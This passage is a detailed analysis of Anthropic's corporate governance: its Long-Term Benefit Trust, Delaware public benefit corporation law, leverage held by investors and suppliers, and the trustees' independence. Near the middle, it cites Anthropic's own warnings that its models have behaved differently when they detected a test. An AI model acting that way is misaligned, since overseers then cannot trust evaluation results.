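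Public investors could thus have a say over the Trust, but only when the founders are split. The founders would still vote as individuals, and their tenth of the company amounts to about 15% of the Class A stock, because Amazon, Google and the company's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of Anthropic in Class N shares. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke, according to Rijo.

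The number of founders needed for control falls as they leave. It takes four when the group has six or seven members, three when it has four or five, and only two when it has three. Two people could then cast a majority of the general vote and supply the founders' half of an override. Founder control looks hardest to defend at that stage, even to someone who trusts all seven founders today.

### After the founders

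The Class F share lapses once too few founders remain in Founder LLC, which could happen in a few years or several decades. Lichtenberg notes that the Class T share has no expiry date.

Once the founders' share lapses, the Class A holders have the whole general vote. But the lapse also staggers the board, so a shareholder campaign could need three annual meetings to win the three general seats, and the Trust would still hold four seats.

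The staggered terms could also limit the trustees' power to remove directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can dismiss a director on a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. Approving a reckless model might not count as cause. If the Class T directors join the three groups without an exception, the trustees could have to wait up to three years to replace someone they can now dismiss at any time. An exception seems likely because so much of the Trust's design depends on the power to remove directors, but whether the new charter includes one is among the first things to check.

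Mowshowitz is right to expect the Trust to control the board at this point. No other holder of votes could fill as many seats as the Trust's four. The Trust needs the committee's consent to fill one of them, but the committee would no longer have a founder's majority behind it. Once all four of the Trust's directors were in place, they could normally choose the committee's members.

Whether the Trust would also be safe from an override depends on who takes over the founders' role in one. If nobody does, the employees could not act alone, and the trustees would become almost impossible to remove, which is the danger the failsafe was meant to prevent. If the Class A holders take over that role, they and the employees could abolish the Trust together, and a buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock would need only the employees' agreement. Investors could then gain, perhaps decades after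 Series G, a power over the Trust that they did not have when they invested their $30 billion.

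## What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

If the founders and employees abolished the Trust, Anthropic's directors would still owe the duties that Delaware imposes on the board of every public benefit corporation. Those duties come from eight short sections that Delaware added to its corporate code in 2013 and loosened in 2020.

### Three interests without weights

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a company of this kind must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its board must then run the company in a way that balances:

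- the financial interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects; and
- the public benefit that the charter names.

Anthropic has described the law both as permitting this balance and as requiring it, and both descriptions are fair. Directors must balance the three considerations, but the statute sets no weights, order of priority or minimum for any of them, so directors can decide where the balance lies.

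The statute also protects directors when they balance the interests it requires them to consider. A director satisfies the duties owed to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The law requires directors to find out how a decision would affect the public, but it rarely dictates what they decide. Suppose Anthropic's board is considering a model that would bring in $5 billion a year, and the company's testers think it might help someone attack a power grid. The statute protects directors who read the test results and question the testers, whether they then release the model or shelve it. A director who never opened the test results would risk losing that protection, as would one whose family firm was about to become the model's first customer.

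Under these rules, owning stock counts as a conflict of interest only if it would also be one at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei would normally count as disinterested in a vote on the $5 billion model, even though his shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

### What directors may refuse

Anthropic's directors could refuse a profitable surveillance contract because it would harm the people being watched, even if the contract were secret and posed no risk to the company's reputation. The board of a conventional corporation would need some argument that refusing helped its shareholders.

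The difference is greater when a company is for sale. Once the directors of a conventional Delaware company decide to sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available to the stockholders. Lawyers call this rule *Revlon*, after a 1986 case.

Suppose Anthropic's board had decided to sell the company and had two offers. One buyer would pay $100 a share and stop most safety testing, and the other would pay $90 and continue it. With roughly 17 billion shares, the second offer would be worth about $170 billion less. A conventional corporation's board would have to take the first offer, but the statute would allow Anthropic's board to take the second without requiring it to.

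A conventional board that has not put the company up for sale can usually reject an offer if it believes in good faith that its own long-term plan is worth more. A public benefit corporation's freedom to refuse a bid is therefore less unusual than Gadinis's Twitter example suggests. Public benefit status matters most when the board has to choose between buyers.

### The first ruling

Until July 2026, lawyers had to infer most of these requirements from the statute's wording. On July 29, Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, became the first to decide how *Revlon* applies to a public benefit corporation, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

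The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. It needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to satisfy its lenders. Two of those lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in new financing if they could convert roughly $109 million of MPower's debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, about a seventh of the price in MPower's last funding round, and full conversion would give the two of them nearly 85% of the company.

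MPower's board appointed three independent directors to consider the offer. They had their own lawyers and a financial adviser who looked for better deals. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a stockholder vote, which the chief executive and the company's lawyer had also recommended. The three directors approved the deal without a vote, and holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued.

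Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to pursue the best price alone, because that would contradict their duty to balance. Courts might still examine whether such directors acted reasonably in a sale of control, a question he left open. He did not need to answer it, because the stockholders had not alleged enough to defeat the statutory protection:

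1. **Disinterested.** The stockholders conceded that the three directors were.
2. **Informed.** The stockholders complained that the search for other deals was not thorough enough. That concerned only their own financial interests, and they alleged nothing about whether the directors had informed themselves about the other interests they had to balance.
3. **Ordinary, sound judgment.** Cook treated this as the test for corporate waste, under which a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got cash it badly needed.

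The stockholders argued only in a later brief, and without specific facts, that the directors had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected the argument.

No court appears to have found that directors broke the balancing duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati wrote that there had been no direct case law on public benefit corporations before this case. It concluded that a board acting in an informed and disinterested way, with a rational purpose, should have "significant protection and flexibility". The firm has an interest in that reading because it represents Anthropic and helped design the Trust, but the court's opinion supports it.

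The ruling strengthens one premise of the case for Anthropic's safeguards, which is that directors can give up revenue for the mission without a court punishing them. But the directors who won had approved a deal that would hand a mission-driven company to its financiers, even though most of its stockholders objected. If Anthropic ran short of cash and its board gave its lenders whatever they asked for, the directors could rely on the same protection.

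Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, warns against drawing broad conclusions from the decision. The stockholders had conceded a good deal and had not asked to inspect the company's records before suing, and a higher court may still disagree.

Gibson Dunn also reads the opinion as suggesting that stockholders must show that the board was unreasonably uninformed about *all three* interests, not just one. If later judges agree, a stockholder who proved that Anthropic's board had ignored the company's safety tests could still lose because the board had studied the finances carefully. That would be a strange result for a law that requires balance, and a judge hearing a safety case might well decide that ignoring one interest is enough.

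### Who may sue, and what it costs

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. Ordinary Delaware companies have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on H2O, a platform for open law textbooks.

At the Series G valuation, with all shares priced alike, the minimum came to:

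2% × $380 billion = $7.6 billion

Shareholders need 2% of the company's shares to sue, a stake worth about a quarter of the $30 billion round. An investor who bought an average-sized stake in the round held about 0.2% of the company, so roughly ten of them would have had to sue together. Amazon and Google presumably held enough to sue alone, since the threshold is based on shares rather than votes.

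The listing made suing far cheaper. In a company with shares on a national exchange, stockholders need either 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. At the $83 that Anthropic charged in its public offering:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

This is about one share in 700,000. At the same price, 2% of the company would have cost $28 billion. Stockholders can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each could bring a case. A pension system the size of New York City's could bring one with $6 of every $1 million it manages.

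An AI safety charity could therefore buy the right to sue, but so could a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety. Directors must balance three kinds of interests, including the stockholders' financial interests, and a stockholder can sue claiming that the board gave those too little weight.

Other rules make the right less useful than its price suggests:

- **Timing.** Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must ordinarily have owned shares when the board made the decision. People who first bought in November 2026 could not challenge Anthropic's decision that February to drop its commitments to pause.
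- **Damages.** Delaware lets a charter spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict does not commit either one merely by failing to balance. Stockholders who won would more likely get a court order against the decision than money.
- **The company's own rules.** Many Delaware companies require stockholders to bring such suits only in Delaware's courts. A charter can also go the other way and treat a failure to balance as bad faith. Anyone planning a suit would have to check the charter and bylaws that Anthropic published in October for terms like these.

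Stockholders may gain more from asking to inspect the company's records than from suing. Delaware law lets them do so if they have a proper purpose, and Cook faulted MPower's stockholders for not trying. Board minutes that showed no discussion of a model's dangers would be the kind of evidence those stockholders lacked.

The Trust almost certainly cannot sue under this statute. It owns one share, with no claim on the company's value, so it meets neither the 2% test nor the $2 million test. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the mission, but they would need other stockholders to sue those directors.

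Anthropic's users and the wider public cannot sue under the statute either. Under its terms, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. People harmed by a model may have claims under other laws, such as negligence or consumer protection law, but they can't ask a court to decide whether Anthropic's board balanced their interests properly. The statute also doesn't authorize a public official to enforce the board's duties, as state attorneys general often can for charities.

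### Who can hold the trustees to their duties

A different part of Delaware law governs the Trust. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) treats a purpose trust as valid even though it has no beneficiaries, provided its purpose is not impossible to achieve. The trust must still have an enforcer, someone who can enforce it. Its terms can name one, and if they don't, or if nobody they name is still willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one.

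Morley and colleagues explain that the company itself and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce Anthropic's Trust. Enforcement by the company is circular, because Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company sues the trustees, and the trustees elect most of the board. The stockholders are more independent of the trustees, and they could sue over lost profits, since the Trust's purpose includes the pursuit of profit.

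The Delaware Code of 2020 also mentions people with an interest in a trust's declared purpose. Laws of this type commonly let such people ask a court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The Trust's purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, so almost anyone could claim such an interest. A court would probably be wary of a claim that broad, particularly while the company and its stockholders can still act.

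Delaware revised these rules in its Trust Act 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust. Anyone who accepts the role of enforcer also accepts the authority of Delaware's courts, according to a summary of the bill on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation. If a purpose trust has no identifiable beneficiaries, the enforcer can take part in settling disputes over the trust, or in modifying it, out of court. These procedures ordinarily need the trustees' agreement too, so they don't seem to create a new way to override the trustees. But they do let the company or its investors represent the Trust's purpose, a role that beneficiaries would fill in other trusts by representing themselves.

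### Who defines and measures the benefit

At least once every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must set out objectives, standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. Delaware does not require the company to have the statement audited by an outsider or to publish it, though the company's charter or bylaws can require either.

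The statute requires Anthropic to report facts about whichever measures its board picks. The board could, for example, measure the company's benefit to humanity by the number of safety papers it publishes, the number of diseases its models help to treat, or how often its models assist with dangerous requests. Anthropic might do very well on the first two and badly on the third.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that people inside the industry will choose well when they decide what counts as a public benefit. She told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members really believe their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. She expects the real test to come when providing the benefit is costly. Investors have little precedent, because the public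 benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

Writing four days after the October filing, Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, was more worried about whether Anthropic would detect and disclose its failures than about how it defines success. He thinks Anthropic has done well at writing rules for itself and explaining clearly how it applies them. But he points to the company's own warnings that its monitoring misses some uses of its models and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. A statement to stockholders can be only as accurate and complete as the company's own knowledge. Gadinis concludes that Anthropic's governance can protect its promise to the public but cannot fulfil it alone.

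Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, is more pessimistic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). She compared Anthropic with Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and OpenAI, which went from nonprofit to public benefit corporation. She concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests, whatever their legal form. Three companies in the same expensive race are too few to show that legal form never matters, but her conclusion is consistent with the statute, which protects directors whichever way they decide.

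A company can also change its stated benefit, as Anthropic did after 2021, or give up public benefit status. Before 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of stockholders to approve giving up the status. An ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter requires more, and the founders hold an ordinary majority. But the board has to propose the change first, so the Trust's directors could stop it if they held a majority of board seats and voted together.

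The reply to these critics is that Delaware's legislators left directors, rather than courts, to decide how much good a company should do. Directors answer to whoever elects them, which means investors in most public benefit corporations, but the trustees and the founders at Anthropic. If the trustees think the board is measuring the wrong things, they can press it to adopt better standards, and can replace three of the directors if it refuses.

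## What power investors hold without votes

Directors have to keep the company funded, so investors can influence them without electing them. Amazon and Google cannot elect anyone to Anthropic's board, but they sell it much of its computing power, help sell its models, and have promised it more money if it meets certain conditions. Other investors have had several chances a year to decide whether to buy more of its stock. This kind of power can be considerable. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the chief executive's dismissal.

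Many of Anthropic's contracts have been public since October 2026, so much is known about its investors' rights. Much less has been reported about investors using their position to influence the company. The rest is inference about what Anthropic's leaders might do, without being asked, to keep investors content.

### The investors' director

Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. In the charter as it stood that September, loops found only one special power attached to the seat. If Razavi did not approve certain new issues of stock, such as those under an employee option plan, anti-dilution provisions took effect. Such provisions usually let existing investors convert their preferred stock on better terms, so the new shares reduce their ownership stake less. Razavi could therefore increase the dilution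 that other shareholders bore from an option plan, but could not forbid the plan.

loops expected the investors' director to have further powers under the investors' rights agreement, a contract that was still private at the time. Anthropic then published it with the draft prospectus, as Rijo records. Such agreements typically entitle large investors to regular financial information, a chance to buy part of each new round, and help in selling their shares to the public. Some also list decisions that need the approval of the investors' director, and Anthropic's investors had an arrangement like that under earlier versions of the charter. Most of these rights ordinarily end when a company lists.

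Razavi stayed on the board after the listing as its only outside investor, according to *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (Ciobanu, 2026). She still sees the board's papers and can argue with the other directors, but she now needs the founders' votes to keep her seat.

### Shareholders who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google have much closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary shareholder does. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026. Of this, $8 billion went into convertible notes and $10 billion into non-voting preferred stock. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's filings with those of its partners, found that Amazon valued its position at $238.7 billion by the end of September.

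Google and Amazon also bought a non-voting class of stock, Series G-2, shortly after the February round. Google bought about $10 billion under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a reading of the October filing. Together they invested half as much as all the February investors combined.

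Anthropic has promised to spend much more with its cloud providers than they have invested in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts from the amended filing, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The table lists them with the stakes that Zinner took from the final prospectus. Those stakes exclude the extra shares the banks bought.

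| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% | Not disclosed |
| Minimum that Anthropic must spend | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |
| Further funding on offer | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion | None known |
| Main conditions on that funding | Milestones for computing capacity | Revenue targets and terms of other computing agreements | |

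Contracts cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. Amazon is already above 12%, so it presumably waived its cap when its notes became shares at the listing. The caps give Anthropic little protection because the investors can lift them alone. They probably serve the investors more, since a larger stake can bring different accounting rules and closer attention from regulators.

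Investors have more direct influence through the conditions on their further funding. Amazon releases its money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements, so Anthropic gets more of the money by expanding with Amazon. Google's funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses a target. If the board held back a profitable model and revenue fell short, Google could delay its money while Anthropic was already earning less.

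Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it could forgo before Google gained the right to wait. The listing has made this right less important, because Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of the cash Anthropic now has.

Another of Amazon's rights was probably of little use in practice. Before the listing, Amazon held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that the ownership cap had kept from becoming shares. When the loans came due, Amazon could recover the money by "set-off", keeping payments it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements instead of waiting for Anthropic to pay. But these were apparently the same notes that Amazon valued at $146.2 billion because they could turn into stock, so it would have made no sense to demand $6.2 billion instead.

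Broadcom is more like an ordinary lender. The notes it accepts in place of rent for chips carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", according to Rijo. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock at the listing, but the notes and chip leases give Anthropic much more reason to listen to it.

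Non-voting stock also makes these relationships harder to see. US disclosure rules define a company's principal holders and related parties largely by their voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as a result, Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant to show dealings with insiders. Anthropic describes them elsewhere in the document, but readers have to connect the separate descriptions themselves.

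### Bills that do not fall when sales do

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and the company projects $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months.

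These contracts could influence the board even if no supplier ever tried to. Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", and can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, a contrast Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

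Anthropic's fixed costs have shrunk as a share of its revenue as it has grown. It spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later, because revenue had grown faster than those costs. In a slowdown the share would rise again. If revenue fell by 30% and computing costs stayed the same, it would go from 55% to 79%.

A board that holds back a model loses the revenue and saves little on chips, whereas a drug company that cancels a product can at least stop buying the ingredients. This gives directors a reason to prefer release, though it is an inference that they think this way, and no published record shows a director making that argument. Anthropic could still use some of the idle chips for safety research and for further testing of the model, which may take months.

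The total overstates Anthropic's firm obligations, because some payments depend on suppliers delivering capacity that does not exist yet and others come from contracts that Anthropic can leave. The largest of these contracts is with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Zinner puts its value at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

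That flexibility gives SpaceXAI some power as well. It develops models that compete with Claude, and from the spring of 2027 it could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power at three months' notice. Amazon and Google have no known right to withdraw so easily. SpaceXAI owns no part of Anthropic, but for at least a year or two it may have more power over the company than Amazon and Google, the two largest shareholders.

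Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies for sales. Their online marketplaces, which bill customers and pass the money on after taking a fee, brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic wrote in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes. The dependence may have peaked, since the marketplaces' share was 48% in the first half of the year, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. If a marketplace dropped Claude, Anthropic could sell directly to many of these customers, although some would stay with their cloud provider and choose another model.

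### The need for the next round

Anthropic sold stock four times between September 2025 and November 2026. A chief executive who expects to raise money again in a few months knows what would put investors off without being told. He can avoid a fight with an important investor or soften the wording of a policy, and this kind of influence leaves almost no evidence for outsiders to find.

In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in an internal message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. In a 2024 essay, he had argued that democracies needed to set the terms on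 which powerful AI enters the world.

The memo proposed that any investment from the Gulf be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors gained no leverage over the company. But Amodei did not think this would remove the risk. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, he wrote that an implicit promise to invest in later rounds could give the funds "some soft power" and make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried about whether Anthropic could raise the largest possible sums on these terms. He proposed seeing how much it could raise without concessions, and holding firm if the funds asked for more.

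Seven months later, the Gulf funds MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority and the Singaporean funds GIC and Temasek took part in Series G. Anthropic did not announce any special rights for the four funds. The exhibits that Rijo lists include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but none with a sovereign fund. The funds probably bought preferred stock on much the same terms as other investors, but side letters giving particular investors extra information or privileges are common, and Anthropic may not have had to publish any that had lapsed.

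Even if the four funds supplied half the money in the round, they received less than 4% of the company between them. Any influence they had over Anthropic would have come from the prospect of more money, as Amodei predicted. In May 2026 GIC co-led Series H, and MGX and Temasek invested again, according to GIC. This fits both Amodei's account of soft power and the simpler explanation that the funds liked an investment that was rising so fast in value.

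The memo is still the best direct evidence that money can shape Anthropic's decisions before anyone makes a demand. The company's chief executive described this influence himself, and he had already changed his position on Gulf money because he thought Anthropic needed capital to stay at the front of the field. The memo is not evidence that the funds later asked for anything, or that Anthropic softened a safety decision to please them.

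### Investors and the Pentagon dispute

The clearest recorded attempt by investors to influence Anthropic came within weeks of Series G. The US Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the safeguards on its AI. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on March 4 that some investors were rushing to limit the damage.

Fortune (2026) reported that some investors were unhappy with Amodei's hard line, while opinions differed about how much harm the dispute could do, since the government contract was worth only about $200 million. Lightspeed and ICONIQ, both Series G investors, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Amodei.

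Jassy had also met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Fortune, citing Semafor, reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, described the company's best-known backers as silent. However, an industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote a letter expressing concern about the designation. A trade group's letter is much safer for Amazon, which sells cloud services to the government, than a public stand by its chief executive.

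An investor can pressure a company by refusing to help it, and Anthropic's leaders must have noticed who kept quiet. The published accounts do not include any threat to withhold chips or money, or what Jassy said to Amodei. The partners' later agreements also suggest that they did not punish Anthropic for its stand. That same month, Google signed its agreement to invest $10 billion, and in April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later.

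When investors with billions of dollars at stake call for calm, that is pressure even if they make no threat. The episode also shows that this pressure can be weak when investors disagree. If one large holder tells an executive to compromise and another tells him to stand firm, he can do what he already wanted to do.

### What competition authorities concluded

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, even without control of the votes. Material influence means the ability to affect the other company's behavior in the market, and it can come from a minority shareholding, board representation, or a financial or commercial arrangement.

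In November 2024 the authority concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through their partnership. It had closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership that September because Anthropic's sales in Britain were too small, and the two companies' combined share of the relevant markets too low, for the merger rules to apply. The authority did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence, so Anthropic's defenders can cite only the Google decision as a finding of independence.

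Both decisions date from when Anthropic was much smaller. It took in about $33 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, so its British sales have almost certainly passed the £100 million threshold that has applied since 2025. The authority could now examine a large new deal with Amazon that it would have had no power to review in 2024. Under its guidance, it may examine any shareholding of 15% or more, which may be one reason for the 14.99% cap on Google's stake.

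Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They reported in January 2025 that such deals could give cloud companies rights to be consulted and some control, and could require the AI company to spend much of the investment on its investor's cloud. The report was not a ruling and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

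The US Justice Department went further in its case against Google's monopoly in internet search, proposing in November 2024 that Google be made to sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic opposed this in court, arguing that without Google's investment the largest technology companies would dominate the most advanced AI. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, and the court's remedies that September did not require a sale. Anthropic's argument suggests that it could not easily have replaced its investors at the time, when it had raised far less money than it has now.

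These authorities were also asking about competition, which is only part of what matters here. An investor that wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner might well increase competition but make the company less safe.

### What Anthropic can afford to refuse

Apart from Amazon's and Google's stakes, investors' holdings in Anthropic were widely dispersed even before the listing. In March 2026, Fortune counted roughly 270 holders besides the largest ones. A fund with 0.2% of the company can sell its shares or call the chief executive, but neither is much of a threat when other investors are eager to buy.

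The large suppliers are harder to replace, although Anthropic has several. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all sell it computing capacity, so a supplier that made unwelcome demands would risk losing later orders to a rival. Moving existing work is slower, because Amazon and Google each design their own chips, and software written for one kind often needs substantial rewriting to run well on another. New capacity also takes a long time to build, so Anthropic orders it far ahead.

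Amazon and Google could do without Anthropic's payments more easily than Anthropic could do without their chips. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment is about 4% of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 1.5% for Amazon, compared with 63% for SpaceX. Amazon has more to lose than its revenue figure suggests, though, because its stake in Anthropic was worth more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it over ten years. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power to win a dispute, it would put that stake at risk and hurt its own chip business, since Anthropic is, according to Albergotti, the largest user of Amazon's custom chips.

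Amazon has little to gain from a cautious Anthropic. It makes money from Anthropic's growth through its shares, its sales of computing power and its marketplace fees, and could lose on all three if Anthropic held back an important model. Amazon would have good reason to argue against the delay and could easily get a meeting to do so. Such informal persuasion is probably the most common way a shareholder without votes might influence the company, and it requires no contractual right.

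Anthropic's cash partly determines how much weight it has to give such arguments. According to figures from Mowshowitz and Zinner, the company had nearly $250 billion after the listing, enough to pay the first year's commitments three and a half times.

If the board held back a major model for a year and revenue fell to half its recent pace, Anthropic would take in roughly $34 billion. Its first year's computing commitments would exceed that by about $37 billion, and salaries and other expenses would add to the shortfall. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its cash and still have most of the cash left. The share price would surely fall, and employees and investors would complain, but the company would not have to ask Amazon, Google or a sovereign fund for help.

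The cushion will shrink if Anthropic keeps ordering chips at its present rate. If the $451.6 billion projected before the end of 2030 covers the whole period from October 2026, it averages about $106 billion a year, well above the company's recent revenue. Anthropic is therefore counting on rapid growth. Without it, the company would have to return to its investors in a much weaker position than in February 2026, when they were competing to buy its stock.

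## Who the trustees are and how independent they are

Almost everyone with power over Anthropic gains when it grows, including its founders, its employees and the partners that supply its chips. The trustees are meant to be the exception, but how independent they are depends on the Trust's rules, who they are, how they were recruited and what they hope to do after they leave the Trust.

### Nine trustees in three years

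Nine people have served on the Trust since Anthropic introduced it.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Announced | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | September 2023 | In office |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | September 2023 | December 2023 |
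| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, an anti-poverty charity | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement | September 2023 | January 2026 |
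| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank | June 2025 | In office |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | In office |

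Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic (2026) said in January that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms" and gave no other reason.

The Trust has not had five trustees since Matheny left. It had three from April 2024 until Fontaine joined fourteen months later, and it fell to three twice more in 2026. Investors apparently had not voted to make the Trust smaller, a possibility Kingston raised during the last of these periods. Kahn (2026) reported on October 21, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that Stubbs was filling one of two open seats. Anthropic appears to have announced nobody for the other by early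 December.

The Trust had only three members when Anthropic announced each of Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as directors. Christiano may have helped choose Kreps, whose election Anthropic announced the month after he left. If a simple majority of trustees is enough to elect a director, two people could have decided each of these appointments. The Trust also had only three members, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, when Series G closed.

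### Money, and the trustee who joined the company

Trustees own no stock in Anthropic, and Anthropic says it pays them only for their time and service. The fee is a small threat to their independence, because a trustee who wanted to keep it would need the other trustees' votes each year, not the approval of Anthropic's managers. People like Bernanke also have plenty of other ways to earn money.

These rules have a bigger gap when it comes to trustees' future jobs. When Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, he planned to leave Carnegie in July and return to Stanford University to run two programmes. Instead, he left the Trust in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports.

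Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go straight from overseeing Anthropic's managers to working for them. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee, and he may not have discussed the job until shortly before he took it. But a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonise the people who could offer it. Companies like Anthropic also usually pay senior executives partly in stock, so a trustee who has no financial stake now may reasonably expect to get one later. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which would bar trustees from working for the company for a year or two after they leave.

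One of the three trustees serving when Trust-appointed directors first made up a majority of the board became an Anthropic executive within about four months.

Trustees' employers could also benefit from Anthropic's success. Shah runs a global health charity and Fontaine runs a think tank, and both kinds of organisation depend heavily on donations. Anthropic's board decides what the $70 billion Public Benefit Fund gives away, and the founders have together pledged even more. There is no sign that either man's organisation has been offered any of this money, but a health charity would be a natural recipient. A rule about trustees' own shares doesn't prevent this kind of conflict. The Trust could deal with it by publishing any donations to trustees' employers, or by refusing them while the trustee serves.

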